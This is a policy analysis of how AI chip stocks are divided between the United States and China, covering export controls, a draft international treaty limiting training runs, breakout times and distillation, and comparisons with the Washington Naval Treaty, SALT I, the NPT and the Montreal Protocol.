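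The rule may redirect chips more than it reduces sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting. If she is right, the chips will go to buyers who don't serve Chinese tenants, and many of those buyers are presumably in the United States. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures.

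#### Freeze-in-place and sliding scale

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in 2025 just after the United States allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip, distinguishes two approaches to export controls. Under "freeze-in-place" controls, the United States tightly limits the chips China may buy, to maximize its lead in AI. Under a "sliding scale", it lets Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Chinese customers keep depending on American technology.

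Freeze-in-place controls limit the quality of the chips China can import while everyone else's chips get faster, so China's share of the world's compute tends to fall. A sliding scale would slow that fall, or reverse it if China could buy enough chips.

Current policy mixes the sliding scale with freeze-in-place. Approving the H200 followed the sliding scale, but if the limit stays there while Nvidia sells Rubin chips and their successors, the policy will become freeze-in-place again at a higher level. The November rule makes the policy stricter by closing off access to rented chips. Rhodium Group also expected controls on chipmaking equipment to remain even under a sliding scale, since Nvidia has no interest in helping Huawei's suppliers.

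Rhodium Group doubted that a sliding scale would be stable. Better Chinese chips would push Washington to relax its controls, which gives Beijing another reason to support Chinese chipmakers and limit imports. Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits this prediction quite well. In an agreement, an American promise to allow exports might therefore not raise China's share much unless China also promised to let the chips in.

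### What could turn the trend

China's best chance is probably a rapid expansion of its memory production. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese manufacturers start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much, even if its output stayed at its 2028 level. Huawei also plans to stack processor layers to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, but its first AI chip with this technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

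A comment in the LessWrong discussion gives a more optimistic view of China's chances after 2030. By then, it suggests, China might have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips, while the United States runs short of electricity. The comment includes no worked forecast, but its timing is compatible with Epoch AI's view that China's machines will probably not be ready until after 2030.

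Slow grid connections and permits could reduce the American share earlier if chips became plentiful. Chips are now scarce enough that if one American site is delayed, its chips may go to another. If power became the tighter limit, companies would have more reason to build abroad, and the American share by territory could fall even if China bought nothing. American companies would still own many of those chips, so their share by ownership might barely change.

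Europe 2031 lists large announced projects outside the United States and China, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 4 in South Korea. Projects in these four countries, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts. Yet Europe 2031 forecasts that all countries other than the United States, China and those in Europe will have only around 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade, and that Europe will have less. Europe and these other countries together would have less than 22%, compared with about 18% of the supply since 2022.

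Many of these projects may also be delayed or never built. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Building in the Gulf would not free these countries from American influence. Rhodium Group expected the agreement between the United States and the Emirates to contain security requirements that shut out Chinese suppliers.

A war or blockade around Taiwan could change the distribution of new supply much faster than any of this. Most American AI chips would stop arriving, while SMIC could keep making Huawei's, so China's share of the few AI chips still being made could rise sharply. China's economy would still suffer badly. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy.

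### Comparing a freeze with no agreement

Whether a freeze helps or hurts the United States depends on what would have happened without it. The table assumes that the world stock quadruples, which would take about a year and a half at the current pace, and that nobody retires any chips. The shares of new supply are illustrative, and the first set uses Banyan Hill's latest figure for the United States and a mid-range value for China.

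| Case | United States | China | Everyone else | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's shares | 72% | 10% | 18% | 7.2 to 1 |
| Recent trend continues (new supply: US 78%, China 6%) | 76.5% | 7% | 16.5% | 10.9 to 1 |
| More building in the Gulf and Asia (US 60%, China 6%) | 63% | 7% | 30% | 9 to 1 |
| China catches up (US 55%, China 25%) | 59% | 21% | 20% | 2.8 to 1 |

If the recent trend continues, a freeze would leave the United States with a smaller share than it would otherwise reach, and China with a larger one. The objection to national custody would then be wrong about who loses, at least for the next few years. The Institute for Progress's forecast, relayed by ServerNews, of 6 million H100e on Chinese territory at the end of 2027 is consistent with that trend. That would be less than 5% of the world stock if that stock grows from 53 million at the end of 2026 to about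 130 million a year later.

China would get this benefit automatically if all production stopped. If production continued, China would have to buy some chips from abroad. To receive 10% of the roughly 33 million H100e added worldwide this year, it would need 3.3 million. Its own manufacturers can supply about 1.1 million, assuming Huawei makes 80% of their output. The remaining 2.2 million is more than twice what the H200 rule could permit. A treaty that allowed China 10% of new chips but left export controls in place would therefore not keep its share at 10%.

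If China were about to catch up, the same freeze would hold it back, and the comparison would change. Under Epoch AI's forecasts, China is unlikely to catch up before about 2030. Nvidia alone could produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so Chinese manufacturers would have to make about 11 million that year just to reach 10% of the combined total. Epoch AI expects about 1 million from Huawei with Chinese HBM, and even its implausibly large smuggling scenario reaches only 11 million.

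Once China caught up, however, its share could recover quickly. If its share had fallen to 7% by then and it began to receive 25% of new chips, it would be back at 10% after the world stock had grown by only 20%. From then on, a freeze would hold China further below its no-agreement share each year. A five-year freeze starting now would therefore probably give China a larger share than it would have without an agreement. But a freeze of several decades, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary, could leave China with a far smaller one.

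A halt in production would also interrupt China's memory industry at an early stage. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If a halt began now, China would keep its 10% of the stock for as long as the existing chips worked, but CXMT would lose its expected years of growth. When production resumed, Nvidia's suppliers would have much more capacity and experience than CXMT, so China could receive a smaller share of new chips than it would have without the halt.

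## Measuring what a larger stock is worth under training limits

A freeze at today's shares would leave the United States with about seven times as much AI compute as China. Under a strict training limit, the United States could not lawfully use the extra chips to train a larger model, but it could run more copies of existing models, support more research and shorten its breakout time. These advantages depend on different terms, so a negotiator should value them separately.

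### The thresholds and the American lead

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total, a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; techniques from an approved list only |
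| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that may stay outside a declared facility, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

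Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The common limit on training supports this for new models. A thousand H100s can reach the limit within weeks, so developers in any country with one decent data center would hit it long before they ran out of chips. That includes China, which has about 2 million H100e on its territory.

The limit does much less to reduce the lead in existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the draft lets people keep running them. An American company could keep selling the best model it had when the agreement began. A Chinese competitor that was behind at that point could not lawfully train a new model of the same size, and could add only 10^23 FLOP of further training to an old one.

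Training limits change what it means to be some months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The first is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's level. Published estimates usually measure the first. Under the draft, the first gap could be seven months while the follower never catches up, because the training run it would need is illegal. The United States would give up its main way of extending its lead in models, but it could keep much of the lead it has.

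### Running more copies of permitted models

Most of the chips would probably go to inference. American AI companies now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so the limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models would free most of that compute for other work.

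The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a milder version of the same shift. If automated AI research became too dangerous, IFP would encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research to inference, new applications and safety work. It also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. A US government could therefore accept limits on AI research and still insist on keeping its larger stock of chips.

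RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a focus on model rankings misses the main advantage of more compute, which it sums up as "10x More AI Workers". If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times the chips, that country can run about seven times as many copies at once. The extra copies help a lot with jobs that split into independent pieces, such as answering customers, searching software for security holes or screening candidate drugs. They help less when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, or has to wait for laboratory results.

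An operator with a larger stock can also get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running several attempts and keeping the best. Neither method counts as training, because the numbers inside the model don't change. Scher and colleagues treat this kind of improvement as an early sign that limits on training compute may stop being enough. But each additional attempt usually helps less than the one before, so seven times the compute per question yields much less than seven times the quality.

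For services that everyone uses, population matters too. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an American lead of 7 to 1 in chips is nearly 30 to 1 per person. But American data centers also serve customers in other countries, and present demand in China may be modest. ChinaTalk's April estimate implied that AI services there needed about 240,000 H100e running continuously. If demand stayed near that level, 2 million H100e would cover it several times over, and China would lose little by having fewer chips. Wide use of AI agents that work for hours at a time would quickly raise demand enough to change this.

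### Doing more permitted research

Without an agreement, a larger stock of chips helps researchers a great deal because they can try more ideas. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for the final training runs of their models.

The MIRI draft would still let the United States run many more experiments than China. If each country used its whole stock for runs just below 10^22 FLOP, the United States could do about 50,000 a day and China about 7,000, all without approval. At 10^24 FLOP, their chips would allow about 500 and 70 a day. But each of those larger runs would need signatures from American and Chinese inspectors, whose time would limit the number of runs long before the supply of chips did.

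The draft separately restricts research that would make general AI models more capable. That leaves mostly work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars. A country with more chips could train more models for these applications, but data and expertise would probably limit it sooner than compute.

A larger stock might be more useful for breaking the research rules. Since a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no report, a state could secretly use thousands of small runs to search for better algorithms, and more chips would speed up the search. FLOP limits would not catch this, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

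That reasoning weakens once AI systems can do the research. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more automated researchers and so pull further ahead, although in April 2026 it considered the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". IFP has since concluded that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. Automated researchers run mostly on inference compute, which the draft barely restricts. Scher and colleagues accept that controls would also have to cover inference if a model could substantially automate AI development. Without such controls, a country with more inference compute would also be ahead in research.

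### Breaking out

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and training achieves 40% of the peak. The United States, with 14.4 million, can perform about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP per second, and China, with 2 million, can perform 8 × 10^20.

| Forbidden run | All American chips | All Chinese chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (500 times the limit) | About 1 day | About 7 days | 6 days |
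| 10^29 FLOP (100,000 times the limit) | About 200 days | About 4 years | More than 3 years |

The ratio is the same in both rows, but the difference in time matters more than the ratio because other states need time to notice a violation and respond. If that takes them a month, either country could finish the smaller run before they respond, and the American lead would be worth little. The lead matters more as the forbidden run grows.

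A quick response to a breakout would limit the advantage of a larger stock. In two months, the United States could complete a run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP and China one of about 4 × 10^27. If other states reliably stopped any breakout within two months, only the United States could finish a run between those two sizes, and neither country could finish a larger one. Nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce superintelligence, so both governments would have to plan for the whole range.

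For the stock and training speed assumed here, these times are lower bounds, since chips at separate sites cannot all work as one. They also assume that a government could take every chip in the country from its present users. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operating stock. With 1.7 million H100e, OpenAI would need about nine days for the smaller run and almost five years for the larger. To complete a 10^29 FLOP run within a year, the US government would need about 8 million H100e, more than half of the chips on American territory. It would have to combine several companies' chips, which differ in design and software.

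If the whole run had to fit into one data center, its length would depend on the country's largest site rather than its national total. SpaceX's Colossus 2 would need almost two weeks for the smaller run. Huawei's site in Horinger would need about six months, so the American advantage would be 14 to 1, assuming China has no larger site. A real breakout would probably use several sites and fall between the single-site and national cases.

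Faster training or a larger stock would lower the bounds. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve them, and the stock has grown since the end of 2025. With the 45 million H100e estimated for autumn 2026, the larger run would take the United States about three months and China 21 months.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence keeps breakout times short. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling them would also erase the advantage of a larger stock, though the United States and its allies would still know more about how to make new chips.

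### How a compute lead becomes a lead in models

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in compute suggests. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, they have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The Institute for Progress has tried to explain why the gap is so small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this the best work on the question so far and describes three steps:

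1. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese labs. The Institute bases this on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

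Distillation means prompting one model and using its responses to train another, as CNAS (2026) explains. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times.

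A rough calculation also gives about 13 months. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, these trends have the same effect as multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year, so a 16-fold advantage is worth 12 to 13 months, or about three months per doubling. This fits with the careers organization 80,000 Hours likening distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

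One objection is that the 16-fold figure compares top labs, although 80,000 Hours presents it as the ratio between the two countries. The national ratio of about 7 to 1 would imply a lead of only nine months, leaving two or three months for distillation to explain. Even nine months may be too long. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts a lead of three to six months from a fivefold advantage, partly because each country divides its chips among many AI companies and other uses.

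The observed lag is also uncertain. ChinaTalk would add about two months to it because American companies often keep their best models internal at first, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a US government center rated DeepSeek V4 Pro equal to an American model released eight months earlier. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites a Stanford finding that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. This does not directly contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

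Epoch AI notes that the evidence on distillation is thin. Distilling R1 into smaller models saved several-fold compute on a test of science questions but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that across a broad range of tasks the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. The fourfold figure is consistent with that guess.

Distillation may not account for all of the difference. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan argued that distillation does not fully explain China's progress and can improve models only to a limited extent. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A lab that is a few months behind can buy the same training data more cheaply, read about methods that worked, or hire people who have used them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the leader is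 worth more than 6.5 months. If that is right and the true lag is nine months, Chinese labs without any of this help would be more than 15 months behind, further than the Institute's compute ratio predicts.

American restrictions now provide a partial test. Anthropic says its new defenses have reduced the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it does not expect them to work forever. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag of open models, many of them Chinese, could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed models because it lacked access to advanced chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on distillation or the limits on chips caused it.

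#### Distillation under the draft's limits

Under the MIRI draft, distillation would be one of the few ways for a Chinese lab to catch up with existing American models, and the training limits leave room for it. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. Epoch AI mentions that researchers have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Training a model of R1's size, with 37 billion active parameters, on that many tokens would take about 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Training the same model on all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is lawful with the consent of an American inspector.

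A halt would also stop the American models from moving further ahead. Chinese labs could keep learning from the same models for years, as long as American companies gave them access or failed to keep them out. They would probably not catch up completely this way. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning for some kinds of reasoning. The limit of 10^23 FLOP would restrict such reinforcement learning.

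### How better algorithms change the value of a stock

The estimate that 16 times the compute is worth 13 months assumes that developers keep getting more chips and better algorithms. If an agreement stopped chip production, only better algorithms could increase what a given stock can do. The table starts with a capability that needs 10^29 FLOP today and assumes that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It also assumes that both countries know the new methods and that the world stock stays at 20 million H100e.

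| Years of progress | Size of run | All American chips | All Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^29 FLOP | 200 days | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 67 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 22 days | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 7 days | 54 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 hours | 6 days |

Shared progress leaves the ratio between the countries at 7.2 to 1, but in a breakout it eventually helps the smaller holder more. If other states need two months to respond, the United States could finish the run in time after a little more than one year of progress, and China after almost three. Once both can finish in time, the remaining American advantage is a matter of days.

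China reaches any breakout time 1.8 years after the United States, whatever the size of the training run. In today's race, where chips and algorithms both improve, the same 7-to-1 lead is worth about nine months. If research restrictions slowed algorithmic progress so that the same compute could do only 1.5 times as much each year, the delay would grow to almost five years. If they stopped progress altogether, China could never catch up without more chips. The restrictions that make the agreement safer would therefore also preserve the value of the American lead in a breakout.

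This assumes that both countries have the same algorithms. Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute will find better algorithms faster. Those labs have a stronger incentive to try risky ideas that save compute, but labs with more compute can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, which favors labs that can do large runs. A common limit of 10^24 FLOP would remove that advantage from lawful training, but the advantage would return in a breakout.

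Ideas also spread in both directions. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and American labs can copy Chinese methods, especially when Chinese developers publish their models. Under an agreement that restricted research, people would probably share less, and one secret discovery could matter more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would let China match the United States in a breakout with its present chips if China alone found it, or widen the American lead to about 50 to 1 if the United States alone did.

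Over time, progress in algorithms could make the count of declared chips much less important. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. A state's share of the chips in declared data centers would then no longer indicate whether it could train a forbidden model.

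## Comparing with earlier agreements that fixed unequal holdings

The calculations so far assume that governments keep the agreements they sign. Some earlier agreements with unequal terms have lasted for decades, while others ended as soon as the party with less could leave or get better terms.

| Agreement | Unequal starting point | Replacement and growth | How long the terms held | What ended or changed them |
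|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage of 5 : 5 : 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | New ships for old ones, within each country's tonnage | 1923 to 1936 | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | About 2,360 Soviet missile launchers, 1,710 American | No new land launchers; new submarine launchers only in exchange for old ones; better missiles allowed | Five years by treaty, then informally | The US Congress demanded equal limits |
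| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states with nuclear weapons, all other members with none | No limit for the five | Since 1970 | Still in force; permanent since 1995 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Rich countries used far more ozone-damaging chemicals per person | Developing countries could grow for ten years, up to a ceiling | Until 2010 for the main chemicals | Everyone had to stop using them |

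### The Washington Naval Treaty

The 1922 treaty limited capital ships, mainly battleships. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the official document collection Foreign Relations of the United States. Japan's limit was 60% of the American one, while China has about 14% as much AI compute on its territory as the United States.

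The treaty listed by name the capital ships each navy could keep, and the United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap all their others, including those under construction. Each country could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, as long as it stayed within its total tonnage. This rule resembles letting each state replace exactly the compute it loses, which would keep national shares of chips constant. New ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, so the treaty also limited improvements in quality.

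With a few listed exceptions, no country could start building replacement ships until November 1931. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended this ban through 1936, so the three largest navies never used the ordinary replacement schedule.

Japan had reasons to accept the lower limit. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, expected the United States to shrink its fleet in return and so become less of a threat in the Pacific. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*. In exchange, the Americans completed two battleships that were already more than 90% finished, and the British could build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog.

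Article XIX also benefited Japan by prohibiting new fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet fighting near Japan would have had no strong bases nearby, so Japan's position there was stronger than having 60% of the American tonnage would imply.

Japan later asked for equal limits, and the United States and Britain refused. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice. Under Article XXIII, this ended the treaty for all five powers on December 31, 1936, the earliest possible date. The preamble of the successor treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names the United States, France and Britain but not Japan. In 1937, Japan started building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the old weight limit.

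### SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an Interim Agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. This time the United States had the lower limits. The official account in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021) gives 1,054 American land-based launchers and an estimated 1,618 Soviet ones, some still under construction. Including the submarine launchers each side had or was building, the Soviet Union led by 1.4 to 1.

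Neither side could start building more fixed land-based launchers. The United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. Both could put better missiles in their existing launchers.

According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States had recently developed missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, five years before the Soviet Union did. The agreement permitted modernization and did not restrict these missiles, so the number of warheads kept growing while the number of launchers stayed frozen. A quota on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness if the chips kept getting faster.

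Supporters defended the lower American limits by comparing them with what would happen without an agreement. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) says the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles in five years, while the United States could not have launched a new class of missile submarine before 1978. The notes read like a defense of the agreement, so their forecast of Soviet forces may be too high. Critics instead compared the limits with the number of weapons each side had when the talks began. An archival text from the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) says supporters purposely ignored those numbers.

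The United States also had advantages that the agreement left alone, including its long-range bombers and its bases close to the Soviet Union. Even so, the man who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972 says in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that the imbalance worried him deeply. He backed the agreement because President Nixon had promised to modernize American nuclear forces.

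The Senate was less willing to accept unequal limits a second time. Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* records that the Senate adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* describes the result as a mandate for equal limits in all future treaties with the Soviet Union. Formally, Congress only urged the president to seek equal limits, but later treaties included them.

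The two sides agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974, two and a half years after signing the Interim Agreement. Each could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America* (2021). Counting bombers made equality easier to reach because the United States had more of them.

The resulting treaty, SALT II, never entered into force. President Carter signed it in 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its vote. Both governments still said they would observe the limits, but President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986. The demand for equality therefore changed the terms quickly, but an equal treaty took much longer to enter into force.

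### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. All other members must do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

The NPT fixed which members could have nuclear weapons, but unlike the naval treaty and SALT I, it did not fix how many they could have or the ratio between their arsenals. The Soviet arsenal kept growing for almost two decades after 1968.

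The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, offers the other members two main things in return. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to facilitate exchanges of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and requires no specific reduction.

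India's main objection was that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister in 1998, called this "nuclear apartheid". According to a list published by the IAEA, India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, as did 20 other countries, including France, Brazil and Argentina. Those three eventually joined, but India never did, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

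India could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state unless the treaty's cut-off date was amended. Any amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, so each of the five can block it. Staying outside the treaty limited India's access to foreign nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* mentions a 2005 initiative to expand nuclear cooperation with India, which gave India some of the benefits of membership without requiring it to give up its weapons.

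The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995, one serious alternative to making the treaty permanent was a series of renewable 25-year terms. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that before that year's conference, this option seemed the most likely to win consensus. Supporters of a permanent treaty expected to have to win by a majority vote.

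The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, avoided a vote by asking the parties to agree that a majority supported making the treaty permanent. Canada had collected at least 90 signatures in favor, slightly more than half of the membership. States that wanted more disarmament got a stronger review process, a set of principles and a resolution on a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. States later disagreed about whether the permanent extension depended on these other decisions. The draft extension decision published by the United Nations (1995) says that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" and attaches no condition.

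### The Montreal Protocol

When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, industrialized countries used most of the world's CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Freezing each country's CFC use at existing levels would have left poorer countries with few refrigerators and little room to add more.

The protocol required industrialized countries to freeze their consumption at 1986 levels and then reduce it. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay these controls for ten years. During that time their consumption could grow to 0.3 kilograms per person, still well below the level in rich countries.

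The grace period was not enough to bring in China and India. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined.

Industrialized countries largely stopped using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The unequal start mattered less each year because both groups were heading for zero. During the grace period, however, a developing country could gain by using more CFCs between 1995 and 1997, because its later limits depended partly on its consumption in those years. A chip agreement that set quotas from a future register would similarly give countries an incentive to buy chips early.

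### Why weaker parties stayed or left

Japan in 1922 and the United States in 1972 both accepted lower numbers because they expected to do worse without an agreement. Such consent lasts only as long as that expectation. By 1934, Japan's government thought it could do better without one. China might similarly accept a freeze on chips now, while its share is likely to fall without one, but turn against it once it expects its own chip industry to catch up.

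Compensation helped most when it was specific. The United States scrapped ships that Japan could count, and the ozone fund paid for new equipment in factories. Article VI of the NPT is much vaguer and has drawn complaints for decades. The NPT has lasted anyway, probably because most members without nuclear weapons value the assurance that their neighbors won't build them either.

A halt to superintelligence could offer a similar benefit. A government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone could reasonably accept a small share of the world's chips in exchange for a halt, but one that considers the danger exaggerated would mostly see the unequal shares. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the distribution is fair because they disagree about the risk, even if they accept the same chip counts.

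End dates gave weaker parties leverage, although those parties did not always get equality. SALT I's five-year term forced the two sides to negotiate again while Congress was insisting on equal limits. Japan used the naval treaty's end date to leave. NPT members gave up their end date in 1995 and have had no comparable opportunity to bargain since. Malaysia would be in a similar position under the MIRI draft, which also has no end date. China's veto over amendments would put it in a better position but would not give it a right to more chips.

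A country's threat to leave an agreement is stronger if it can build the asset that the agreement limits. Japan had large shipyards and naval designers, and its departure ended the naval treaty for everyone. India could build a bomb without joining the NPT. In both cases, the unequal terms did not restrain a country that was willing to accept the burden of building alone.

The usefulness of an additional unit also mattered. By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so a few hundred more launchers did not change much. That probably made a ratio of 1.4 to 1 easier to accept. Manufacturers had found substitutes for CFCs, so countries could give up the chemicals and still have refrigerators.

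### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

None of these agreements fixed a ratio between two leading powers as unequal as the one in chips. Japan was allowed 60% of the American level in battleships. At that ratio, using the end-of-2025 stock from earlier, China would have 8.6 million H100e to the United States' 14.4 million, but it has about 2 million. The NPT's terms are more unequal, since most members have no nuclear weapons at all, but it allowed both the United States and the Soviet Union to keep theirs. If a Chinese government agreed to a permanent 7-to-1 ratio, it would be accepting a larger disadvantage than those Japan rejected at 5 to 3 and the US Congress rejected at 1.4 to 1.

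**Chips lose value within a few years.** The naval powers could stop building battleships for more than a decade because a battleship had a treaty life of 20 years. The Washington treaty was in force for a little over 13 years. At the present pace, developers would replace their leading chips more than three times in that period. A chip agreement would therefore need a working replacement rule almost from the start, and a dispute over replacements could end it much sooner than the Washington treaty ended.

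**Chips can be used from abroad.** Chinese companies already get about a fifth of their compute from data centers in other countries. The use of chips can therefore be more equal than the holdings, which was hardly possible with battleships or missiles. Article XVIII of the naval treaty, for example, prohibited any transfer that would put a warship in a foreign navy. Foreign access to chips makes a compromise easier, but the country that holds the chips can cut off the user, so China would probably value a million rented H100e less than a million of its own.

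**Most chips have civilian uses.** Limiting a country's battleships did not make its factories less productive. The NPT could also, at least in principle, separate nuclear weapons from nuclear power stations and promise power stations to states that gave up weapons. AI chips cannot be divided this way, so a freeze on them would restrict a country's economy as well as its ability to break out. Chips also have no substitute that would let countries give them up, as they gave up CFCs.

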